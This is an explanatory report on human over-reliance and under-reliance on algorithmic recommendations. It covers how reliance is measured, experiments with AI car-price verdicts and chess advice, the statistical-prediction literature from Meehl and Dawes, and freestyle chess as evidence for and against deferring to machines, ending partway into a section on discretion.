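# Human over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations and its effects on performance and autonomy

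## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is called under-reliance. Researchers first studied both errors in pilots and operators of automated equipment. Doctors now face the same problem with computer readings of scans, judges with risk scores, and programmers with suggested code.

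In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged sixteen times whether a used car's asking price was reasonable, with only two possible answers. They saw an online listing with photographs, mileage, registration year, equipment and the price, alongside an AI system's assessment. Someone who had bought cars before might think a price looked high when the AI called it reasonable, and would have to choose between the two answers. Three independent automotive experts had determined the correct answer for every listing beforehand, so the researchers could count the cases in which following the AI was a mistake.

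### The four outcomes

A recommendation is an answer or action that a machine proposes and a person may accept or reject. Acting on it is called adherence, and deciding against it is called an override. Because the person may follow or override the advice, and the advice may be right or wrong, each decision falls into one of four cells. The percentages are shares of all trials in the used-car experiment.

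| | Advice is right (75%) | Advice is wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Correct decision: 54.2% | Over-reliance: 15.3% |
| Person rejects it | Under-reliance: 20.8% | Correct decision, machine's error caught: 9.7% |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. These are the two correct cells in the table. The table also shows that the same group can both over-rely and under-rely. These participants accepted about 61% of the wrong recommendations they saw and rejected about 28% of the right ones.

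Some researchers instead define over-reliance and under-reliance by the overall rate of adherence. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) say that a person over-relies by following more recommendations than the machine gets right, and under-relies by following fewer. By that definition the car buyers under-relied, because they followed 69.5% of the recommendations of a machine that was right 75% of the time. The 15.3% of trials in which they accepted a wrong recommendation are not counted as over-reliance. The case-by-case definition is more useful for most purposes, but a reader comparing two studies has to check which definition each one uses.

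### When a person improves on the machine

Suppose the machine is right with probability p. The person accepts right advice at rate a and rejects wrong advice at rate b. In a yes/no task there are two routes to a correct decision. Either the machine is right and the person goes along, which happens with probability pa, or the machine is wrong and the person rejects its answer, which happens with probability (1 − p)b and leaves only the correct answer standing. So:

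joint accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b

The machine alone would score p. The person adds (1 − p)b by catching errors and subtracts p(1 − a) by spoiling right answers, and the pair beats the machine only if

(1 − p)b > p(1 − a)

A person with a = 0.95 and b = 0.4 rarely rejects good advice and catches two errors in five. Suppose this person reviews 1,000 cases with a machine that has p = 0.7. The machine makes 300 errors, of which the person catches 120, and gets 700 cases right, of which the person wrongly overrides 35. The joint score is 0.785, clearly better than the machine's 0.7 alone. If the machine instead has p = 0.9, it makes 100 errors, of which the person catches 40, and gets 900 cases right, of which the person wrongly overrides 45. The joint score is then 0.895, slightly worse than the machine's 0.9 alone.

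The person's judgement is the same in both cases, but the more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overrule. With these rates the break-even point is b/(b + 1 − a), or about 0.89, and any machine more accurate than that would do better without this person's overrides. Above that point, improving on the machine quickly becomes harder. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the person still catches two errors in five, they can reject only about one right recommendation in 250 before their overrides do more harm than good.

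The calculation holds a and b fixed, but in real people these rates may change with the machine. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. The errors that a better machine still makes may also be the hardest for a person to spot.

A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong rejects both at the same rate, so b = 1 − a. This special case explains a good deal of experimental data. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if such a person follows 70% of the recommendations of a machine that is right 70% of the time, they will be correct in 58% of cases. As long as the machine is better than a coin toss, they would do best to follow every recommendation, and any nudge towards more adherence will raise their accuracy without making them better at judging advice. There is also a limit to how often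 anyone can override a machine and still match its accuracy. If the machine is right 90% of the time, a person who overrides more than 20 recommendations in 100 will be less accurate than the machine, because at most ten of those overrides can correct errors and the rest replace right answers with wrong ones.

This all assumes two options. With more, a person who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one among those left, which they do with probability c. The gain from overriding shrinks to (1 − p)bc, while the loss stays at p(1 − a), because abandoning a right answer is an error however many alternatives there are. If our careful person faces four options and can only guess among the remaining three, c is one third. The joint score with the weaker machine falls from 0.785 to 0.705, barely above the machine's own 0.7, and with the stronger machine it falls to about 0.868. Noticing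 that something is wrong without knowing the right answer therefore helps much less in a diagnosis with twenty candidates than in a yes/no decision.

### What happened in the used-car experiment

Mishra and colleagues chose three listings with a right verdict for every listing with a wrong one, which fixed p at 0.75. Participants overrode the machine in 30.5% of trials, with right verdicts accounting for 20.8 percentage points and wrong verdicts for 9.7. They therefore accepted about 72% of right verdicts (a ≈ 0.72) and overrode about 39% of wrong ones (b ≈ 0.39). Joint accuracy was 63.9%, about 11 points lower than if they had accepted every verdict. At those rates, they would have improved on the machine's accuracy only if it had been right less than about 58% of the time.

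Participants had some ability to tell good recommendations from bad. If they had followed 69.5% of the recommendations at random, they would have scored about 60%, roughly four points lower than they did. But this gain was too small to make up for how often they overrode the machine. (A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone.) The study's design limits what we can conclude from this. No group judged the cars without advice, so we don't know whether the machine helped these people compared with working alone. Participants also received a fixed £2.50 however well they did, which gave them little reason to study the listings carefully.

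The experiment mainly tested whether showing more of the machine's workings would help. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the written specifications, and once from both. One group of participants saw only the combined verdict. A second also saw the two separate verdicts, a third saw the combined verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all of these.

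Accuracy rose from 61.8% in the group with the least information to 66.9% in the group with the most. The four outcomes show that greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Because three quarters of the advice was right, the extra agreement added about 7.2 percentage points to accuracy and took away about 2.1. If the machine had been right 40% of the time, the same shift would have lowered accuracy.

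Much of the effect of showing separate verdicts came from cases where the photograph-based and specification-based verdicts matched. In those cases, showing both verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. A match did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had set the machine's accuracy at 75% whether or not its two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing both changed almost nothing.

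These finer results are tentative. The wrong verdicts came from only eight listings with matching assessments and eight with conflicting ones. Showing separate verdicts raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and explanations raised it by 2.9 points, which was barely significant. Still, the shift was in the same direction across the measures, as one would expect if people read extra detail as reassurance.

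### First answers and numerical estimates

The used-car participants saw the listing and the advice together, as people do in many real decisions. This design cannot distinguish influence from agreement, because a participant who would have answered "reasonable" anyway counts as having accepted the machine's "reasonable".

The usual remedy is to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then let them revise it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 do this. Researchers then analyse only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, cases where they agree reveal nothing about reliance. In a yes/no task, exactly one of two differing answers is right, so two rates describe people's behaviour. The first is how often they switch when their first answer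 is wrong and the advice is right. The second is how often they keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong.

Asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice changes what counts as over-reliance. Suppose the buyer first answers "reasonable", the machine agrees, both are wrong, and the buyer keeps that answer. The older measure, used in ten of the 22 studies, counts this as over-reliance because the buyer ended up endorsing wrong advice. The newer measure, also used in ten, excludes it because the buyer would have made the mistake unaided. Over-reliance rates based on the two measures are therefore not comparable. Asking for a first answer may also make people cling to it, so experiments that require one may understate how readily people follow advice at work.

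For numerical estimates, accept and reject are too coarse. Someone who guesses a weight, sees an algorithm's figure and moves part of the way towards it has done neither. Researchers instead compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of advice of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it outright. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then gave all of them the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Someone who first guessed 143 and then moved to 152 would have a weight of advice of 9/20, or 0.45. The average was 0.45 among participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm, and 0.30, equivalent to moving from 143 to 149, among those who believed it came from other people.

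The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. More importantly, it shows how far people moved but not whether they should have. A weight of 0.9 is excellent when the advice is 163 pounds but terrible when it is 263. Identifying over-reliance therefore requires a benchmark. For advice from one randomly chosen person, the standard benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two independent guesses tends to beat either one. People typically give such advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35. When Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had pooled the estimates of 314 people, the sensible weight was close to 1. Participants trusted the algorithm more than they trusted a person, but the weight they gave it, 0.34, was still far too low.

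None of these measures fits conversation with a chatbot well. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a long answer can be partly right, that a user may keep its argument but discard its conclusion, and that influence builds up over many turns with no single moment of acceptance. They suggest tracking how much of the system's text users keep in their final version and how often they check its claims. Most of the evidence on over-reliance still comes from tasks with one recommendation and one known answer.

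### A wrong outcome and a careless process

Every measure so far compares a decision with the correct answer, which the person does not know when deciding. Suppose a clinician uses a diagnostic system that is right in 95% of cases like the one at hand, checks the scan, and finds no evidence against the system's answer. Accepting the answer is reasonable, but in about one such case in twenty it will be wrong, and accepting it will count as over-reliance. A colleague who clicks "accept" without opening the scan will usually be right, and this will count as appropriate reliance.

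In ordinary use, "over-reliance" can mean accepting wrong advice or accepting advice carelessly, and researchers use it in both senses. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating where one should not. When they classify reports from a database of AI incidents, however, they count cases where people relied on a system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". People can do this even when the advice they accept is correct. This report uses over-reliance to mean accepting wrong advice, and treats carelessness as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, such as whether the person looked at the case at all.

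The difference matters for diagnosis. In the earlier example, the person with a = 0.95 and b = 0.4, using a machine that is right 90% of the time, gets 105 of 1,000 decisions wrong, 60 by accepting bad advice and 45 by rejecting good advice. This person would have scored higher by never overriding the machine, even though most of the errors are over-reliance and seem to call for more scepticism. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identify this contradiction in published experiments, where a team that performs worse than its machine alone appears to trust it too little, although its errors come mainly from trusting it too much.

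*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares people with an ideal reasoner who sees the case, the person's own answer and the machine's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The paper divides the gap in performance between the person and this ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. It separates the two by calculating how well the ideal reasoner would do if forced to follow the machine exactly as often as the person did.

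Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but correcting the overall rate would have improved their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from failing to tell which recommendations were good. The main calculation overstates the loss because it treats the observed answers as if they were the true probabilities, which gives the ideal reasoner something close to hindsight. A more conservative version supported the same conclusions. If this pattern holds widely, telling people to trust machines less, or more, addresses the smaller part of the problem.

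### Where the terms come from

Concern about misplaced reliance on automation predates present-day AI. In 1997, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation when it is unwarranted, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. They treated both as failures, which matters because an engineer who reduces misuse by making operators suspicious may cause disuse.

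Two years later Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. Participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid. The researchers distinguished errors of omission, in which people missed an event because the aid didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which people followed a wrong prompt although their instruments contradicted it. When the aid failed, people who had it did worse than people who had never had one. Omission errors are hard to classify under the four outcomes because there is no explicit recommendation to reject, so one has to count the aid's silence as advice that all is well.

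Research on forecasting began with the opposite concern, that people rely too little on algorithms. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative. Their participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and either their own or another person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to choose it, although it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of the human's mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the algorithm err either preferred it or were indifferent, though later writers often cited the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

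In 2019, Logg and colleagues used the term "algorithm appreciation" for the reverse pattern, in which people give more weight to identical advice when they believe it came from an algorithm. They found it for the weight estimates, forecasts of song rankings and predictions of whom a stranger would find attractive. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected aversion. Reusing materials from the 2015 study, they found that 88% of participants would rather stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate than on another participant's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate.

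So the two findings are compatible. People tend to start out favouring the algorithm, but less so when the alternative is their own judgement, and they lose more confidence in it after seeing it fail than they would in a human who failed in the same way. Reliance also varies with experience in the field. Seventy US national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs, gave little weight to advice from any source, and when given an algorithm's advice they forecast less accurately than members of the public given the same advice.

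## The case for following the machine: statistical prediction and freestyle chess

Decades of psychology research suggest that people commonly make the security professionals' mistake of giving an algorithm too little weight. The most demanding conclusion of this research, the deference view, is that when a machine predicts better than a person, the person should always act on its recommendation, even when it looks wrong. The view grew out of work on formulas simple enough to calculate by hand.

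### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared expert judgement with statistical methods. An expert predicting whether a prisoner will break parole might read the file, talk to the prisoner and form an overall impression. A statistical method combines a few recorded facts, such as age and previous offences, by a fixed rule. Meehl collected twenty such comparisons, on subjects ranging from academic results to recovery after electroshock therapy. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer*, the statistical method matched or beat the experts in all but one. Even when the two tie, the formula has a practical advantage because it costs far less than an expert's time.

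One might suppose that formulas win because statisticians find the best possible weight for each fact. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in the 1970s that the exact weights matter surprisingly little. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes examined formulas whose weights nobody had optimised. The simplest of them just adds up the predictors:

score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

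Each z is the number of standard deviations by which a case lies above or below the average on one predictor, with the sign reversed if high values predict a worse outcome. In one of Dawes's examples, a psychology department's admissions committee rated applicants for graduate study, and its ratings correlated only 0.19 with how well the faculty later thought those students had done. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the student's college correlated 0.48. The comparison somewhat favors the formula, because the faculty could judge only students whom the committee had admitted, which narrows the spread of the committee's ratings and lowers their correlation with later performance. People also still had to choose the three predictors and know whether a high value on each predicted better or worse performance.

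### From better formulas to deference

Consistency explains much of the formulas' advantage. A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, while a person's answer shifts with mood, fatigue and the previous case. Suppose a judge's rating J consists of a steady rule M plus random variation e, so that J = M + e, and e has nothing to do with the outcome. Then:

correlation of J with the outcome = correlation of M with the outcome × √(share of J's variance that comes from M)

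If half the variance in a judge's ratings is noise, a rule that would correlate 0.50 with the outcome produces ratings that correlate only about 0.35. As Dawes also discussed, a linear model of the judge's past ratings often predicts the outcome better than the judge does, because it keeps the rule and drops the noise.

A defender of experts will reply that e isn't all noise, because the judge may have noticed something that the formula leaves out. Meehl accepted this, and gave the example of someone who is predicted to go to the cinema but has just broken a leg. Such cases are rare, and the deference view holds that people believe they have found one far too often.

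Overriding an accurate machine improves on its answers only when the evidence for an exception is strong. If the machine is right 90% of the time in a yes/no task, whatever prompts the override must be more than nine times as common among its errors as among its correct answers. At 99% accuracy, it must be more than 99 times as common. A leg in plaster meets that standard, but a vague sense that an applicant is different almost certainly doesn't.

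If people can rarely meet this standard, their overrides will on balance lower their accuracy. Among people using the same good machine, those who follow it most closely should then perform best. Meehl's contests did not test this prediction, because they compared experts with formulas, and an expert who has seen the formula's answer might do better than either. Chess came closer to a test, because players of very different strength used engines (programs that evaluate positions and suggest moves) while competing.

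### The amateurs who won in 2005

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalls a match the following year against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a chess engine during play. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With engines they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

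Freestyle chess went further and allowed any combination of people and computers. The website Playchess hosted eight such tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events, between 2005 and 2008. In the first, two Hydra machines, running on 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals, as ChessBase reported in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four teams left, ChessBase tentatively concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster using a computer.

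Four days later a team called ZackS beat a Russian grandmaster, who was working with another strong player and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two New Hampshire amateurs rated 1685 and 1398. Some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player that far behind would expect to score about one point in 300 games without a computer.

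Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs, which he denied. He said that a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten both strong computers and strong players with a worse process. He credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their three computers to look deeply into positions.

Cramton and Stephen described that process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or because their engines agreed on them. Each man explored different lines, and when one of them found something promising, they compared how the engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, evaluated it. They had studied which kinds of position each engine evaluated poorly and had prepared openings by playing hundreds of practice games between engines. Because of this opening preparation,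 they reached move 16 in the decisive game of the final with more time on the clock than they had started with.

The two men who won the most famous victory in freestyle chess gave their machines most of the work but overruled them at least once when it mattered. At move 23 of that game, nearly all their engines recommended a quiet pawn move. The men chose a queen move instead, reasoning that their opponent would have to misplace his own queen to carry out the only plan that made sense for him. They played the pawn move one turn later and went on to win.

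A single tournament is weak evidence, especially since one win and three draws decided the final. Still, ChessBase noted that Cramton qualified for the final of the eighth event in 2008, which makes pure luck less likely. Results from other tournaments are mixed. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) reports that a team driven by Hydra won the second tournament. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor computer playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in a 2007 qualifying stage. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that the computer finished sixth in the final. The engine programmer Vasik Rajlich won that final with his wife Iweta, an international master.

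### Did the closest followers win?

The economist Tyler Cowen made freestyle chess a model for the future of work in *Average Is Over* (2013). He writes that Cramton and Stephen were the best at "aggregating the inputs from different computers" (quoted in New Savanna, 2022). According to The American Interest (2013), Cowen expected many industries to go through three stages. At first, the human is the expert and the computer adds little. The computer then improves until the human only corrects its obvious mistakes. Finally, the human adds nothing and the computer takes over.

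Cowen also says that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, did poorly at freestyle chess because he trusted the engines too little. The book's endnotes, reproduced in *Freestyle chess*, a collection of book extracts, cite Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on these events, as the source of its Nakamura quotation. Behavioral Scientist makes the broader claim that the best freestyle players overrule their machine only a handful of times per game, while confident grandmasters interfere too often. That fits the deference view, but it is an impression of how people played, without a count of their overrides. A grandmaster might also have lost because of slower hardware, worse preparation or clumsy handling of the software.

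In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, however, Nickel describes a game in which a player put too much faith in his engines. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, missed a winning queen check because several engines rated it as no better than a draw, and he traded queens into an equal ending instead. The win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit came only some ten moves later. In tests afterwards, one leading engine, Houdini 4, took 80 minutes to rate Black's position as even slightly better. But Günes's opponent had noticed the danger during the game, because he had a different engine, Komodo, analysing the check. Consulting a wider range of engines might have helped Günes as much as relying on them less.

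The largest dataset comes from *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013). Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared 850 freestyle performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance covered at least 100 moves. He analyzed every position with Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, and recorded how often the player chose the move Stockfish ranked highest and how much value the player's moves lost on average, according to Stockfish's evaluation.

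Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 for matching Stockfish's preferred move, but their average error was slightly higher than the engines'. The two results are compatible because matching counts how often a player finds the preferred move, while average error also depends on how much worse the other moves are. For example, a team that matches Stockfish on 60 moves in 100 and loses 0.1 of a pawn on each of the rest would lose 4 pawns in total. An engine that matches on only 55 but loses 0.08 of a pawn on each of the others would lose 3.6, so its average error would be lower.

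Different time limits complicate the comparison. The engines' good error scores came from one series of matches, in which each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. The freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus a few seconds per move, so some of the engines' advantage may have come from having more time to calculate.

The matching figures do not prove that the most obedient players won, because they measure agreement with Stockfish 4, which did not exist when these games were played. If a team's engine recommended a bishop move in 2006, but the team played a knight move that Stockfish 4 later rated best, the data would record a match even though the team had overruled its engine. Regan chose a later engine on purpose. An earlier version of his study had used Rybka 3 to judge the moves, which could have favoured the many teams that had played with older versions of Rybka.

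If anything, the comparison is mild evidence against always following the machine. An engine playing alone is in effect a team that follows its machine on every move, and such players did much worse than the other teams on matching and only slightly better on error. To find out whether teams that followed their engines closely did better, a researcher would need a record of what each team's engines recommended at each move, what the team played, and how well it did.

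### What chess players lose by ignoring advice

An experiment with chess players in Lebanon fills some gaps in the tournament records because it recorded the players' initial answers, the advice they saw and their final answers. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (2025), Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul asked 102 tournament players to evaluate twenty positions from real games. For each position, the players chose one of four answers stating who was ahead and whether the advantage was slight or large. They had eight minutes for ten positions, then saw another person's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to revise their own. Each player could win $10 if one answer, chosen at random from the 40 they gave before and after advice, was correct.

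In one round, the adviser was an international master rated 2335, higher than any participant, and was right on 75% of positions. In the other, the adviser was an unrated casual player who was right on 15%, worse than random guessing. Some participants knew which adviser they had, while others knew only that either was equally likely.

The table shows the share of correct answers in the rounds with the master's advice. The last row is an estimate of what the players would have scored if they had followed advice whenever the adviser was more likely to be right than they were.

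| | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Before the master's advice | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| After the master's advice | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| If they had followed advice whenever the odds favoured it | about 73% | about 73% |

Good advice helped both groups by 9.6 points, but the lower-rated half missed out on about 30 points by keeping their own answers too often, and the higher-rated half about 22. Choosing whichever answer was more likely to be right would have almost closed the gap between the groups, but it stayed as wide as before. Even when players knew that the master disagreed with them, the lower-rated half kept their own answer 47% of the time and the higher-rated half 53%.

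Even anonymous advice supports the case for deference. An adviser who was equally likely to be the master or the casual player was right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 42% for the stronger half of players and 31% for the weaker half. The average player in either group would therefore have done better by copying the adviser. Yet when the anonymous adviser disagreed with them, the stronger half kept their own answer about 80% of the time and the weaker half 64%. Bouacida and colleagues found no sign that players could tell good anonymous advice from bad, which removes the main justification for following it selectively.

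However, the advisers were people, and chess players may listen more readily to an engine. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists this as a limitation and notes that players regard computer analysis as the gold standard. The master was also right nearly twice as often as the better players, an unusually wide margin. The case for following an adviser depends on the adviser's record. Players who saw the casual player's answers scored three or four points lower afterwards, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

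### When the human partner became a liability

Chess engines kept increasing their lead over the players they advised. Cowen's *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) lists four ways a person could improve on an engine. The person could steer its search away from useless lines, notice where several engines disagree and make them search further, manage the clock, or set a trap in the opposing program's stored openings. Most of these become harder to exploit as engines improve. Disagreements between engines remain useful, but a person has to search deeper to find serious ones, and choosing which engine to trust gets harder as they all approach perfection.

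Whether the person helped also depended on how much time players had. In games lasting a minute or less, people had long since stopped adding anything. At 90 minutes per game, the best teams still beat the best engines around 2008, but by 2013 experienced players were beginning to doubt that they still could. In correspondence chess, with perhaps a day for each move, people still seemed to contribute.

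The 2014 event that Nickel described took place partway through this change. After 18 of 29 rounds, teams of people and engines led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5 over 96 games. The teams had played White, which has the advantage of moving first, more often than Black. Weighting the two colours equally reduces their share of the points from about 56% to 54%. Nearly all their wins came with White, which suggested to Nickel that they gained mostly from better opening preparation. They only broke even over 30 games against the one engine that ran on exceptionally powerful hardware.

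In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), Kasparov said there was still "no doubt" that a person with several programs could beat the best single program, provided the person was a good operator. He added that he was not one himself. After results from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess by playing against itself, Cowen conceded that, for the time being, the human no longer helped. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (December 2018), he advised letting AlphaZero play and keeping the human away.

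Cowen also explained that the human's original job in freestyle chess was to adjudicate between engines, not to replace their judgement with his or her own. The human might side with the engine that handled closed endgames better, or give another more time to investigate a line. Cowen thought this role might return once several programs as strong as AlphaZero existed and disagreed with one another. On this account, freestyle chess gives little support to people who override a single machine on a hunch. It doesn't fully justify passive acceptance either, since an adjudicator has to know where each engine is weak.

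Martin Ford objects in *Rise of the Robots*, in a passage reproduced in *Freestyle chess*, that a machine might also do the job of choosing between algorithms' answers. He argues that comparing the output of several algorithms and picking the best is close to what IBM's Watson did internally when it ranked the results of hundreds of searches.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) simulated the choice to test how hard it is. The study paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine trained only by playing itself. When the two proposed different moves, a third program chose between them. Maia and Leela were about equally strong at first, scoring 40% and 35% of the available points on their own against a common opponent. With a strong chess engine choosing between their moves, the pair scored up to 50%. An "oracle" that could play out the consequences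 of both moves before choosing reached 80%.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with progressively stronger versions while keeping Maia the same. Beyond the first step, neither the chess engine nor a program trained specifically to choose between the partners could do better than the stronger partner alone. The oracle still could, by siding with Maia only rarely. Maia's moves were worth following on a few important occasions, but neither chooser without the oracle's foresight could identify them. No humans took part, so the experiment did not test what an experienced freestyle player might notice. It does show how always deferring to the stronger partner can be the best available policy even when the weaker one is sometimes right.

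*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the writer Gwern Branwen drew a harsher conclusion. Gwern estimated that human partnership with a machine helped in chess for barely a decade and in the board game Go for a year at most, after which the human made the results worse overall. Gwern called it irresponsible to have reassured workers with an example that was bound to become outdated. A reader objected that games with fixed options and complete information do not generalise to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had made exactly that generalisation when it suited them.

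The reply is fair to Cowen and Kasparov, but the reader's objection still limits how far chess can support the case for deference. The whole board is visible in chess, so a player who overrules an engine usually has to judge the same facts better than it does. Cramton and Stephen had a little information that their engines lacked, because they guessed from how long their opponent took over his moves that he had not prepared for their opening. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program may be acting on something the patient mentioned that nobody entered into the computer.

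## The case for human discretion: what people know that the machine does not

Discretion is a person's permission to depart from a recommendation. Its defenders can still accept that formulas combine recorded facts better than experts do. Their case is that some relevant facts go unrecorded, that the machine's designers leave out some goals, and that knowing a person is at risk is different from knowing whether stepping in would help.

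### Broken legs, real and imagined

A fact that a model doesn't record can be decisive. In Meehl's example, a model forecasts whether someone will go to the cinema, but it has no variable for broken legs. A friend who knows that the person has broken a leg should ignore the forecast. The friend has private information, meaning facts about a case that the person has and the machine lacks. Using it takes no special skill at weighing evidence, so the argument holds despite the findings that experts are inconsistent.

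People sometimes have information that an algorithm lacks, particularly in medicine. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) cites a 1989 study in which a doctor predicted the outcomes of critically ill patients better than APACHE II, a standard scoring system. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories as well as reading the test results. In another 1989 study, doctors who saw their patients made better diagnoses than a statistical formula.

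Dawes and his co-authors were not persuaded, because a doctor who predicts better by using extra facts has not shown that doctors combine facts better. They proposed adding whatever the expert noticed to the model, even just an overall impression, and checking whether it predicts anything. By 1991 a revised scoring system, APACHE III, predicted which intensive-care patients would survive to leave hospital better than clinical judgement did.

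Still, no one can list every rare event in advance. The deference view's main reply is that people see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a machine is right in 90% of ordinary yes/no cases, and one case in 1,000 contains a real broken leg that makes its answer wrong. A person spots every real broken leg but also sees one that isn't there in 2% of ordinary cases. Over 1,000 cases, this person correctly overrides the machine once for the real broken leg and about twice by luck, but replaces about 18 right answers with wrong ones. To break even, they could imagine a broken leg in only about one in 800 ordinary cases.

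The psychology department at the University of Oregon had decided to automatically reject applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Dawes tested whether this would exclude anyone the admissions committee would otherwise have admitted. He told the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed, then slipped in any failed applicant who seemed to have a special strength that the numbers missed. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with some special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one. Discretion would have changed no decisions, but the test doesn't show whether the rejected applicants would have done badly.

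Extra information can also fail to help the people who have it. Interviewers for the Pennsylvania parole board met the inmates and had their records, yet none of their ratings correlated more than 0.06 with how parolees behaved over the following year. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules managed 0.22, which is also poor. (As with the admissions committee's ratings, the comparison somewhat favours the formula, because researchers could track only the inmates whom the board released, almost always on the interviewers' advice.)

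In a 1986 experiment, Dawes and two colleagues asked people to pick past winners of a baseball award from pairs of candidates. They told participants that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. In this kind of test, people see a model's answer and may "improve" on it. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tried it in only a few settings.

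The evidence weakens the case for overriding an algorithm on an impression, but it applies less to someone who can name a fact the algorithm lacks, as the cinema-goer's friend can.

### A proxy for the real goal

Even a machine with every relevant fact may predict the wrong thing. Designers need an outcome that organisations record in large numbers, and this is often only a proxy for the one they care about.

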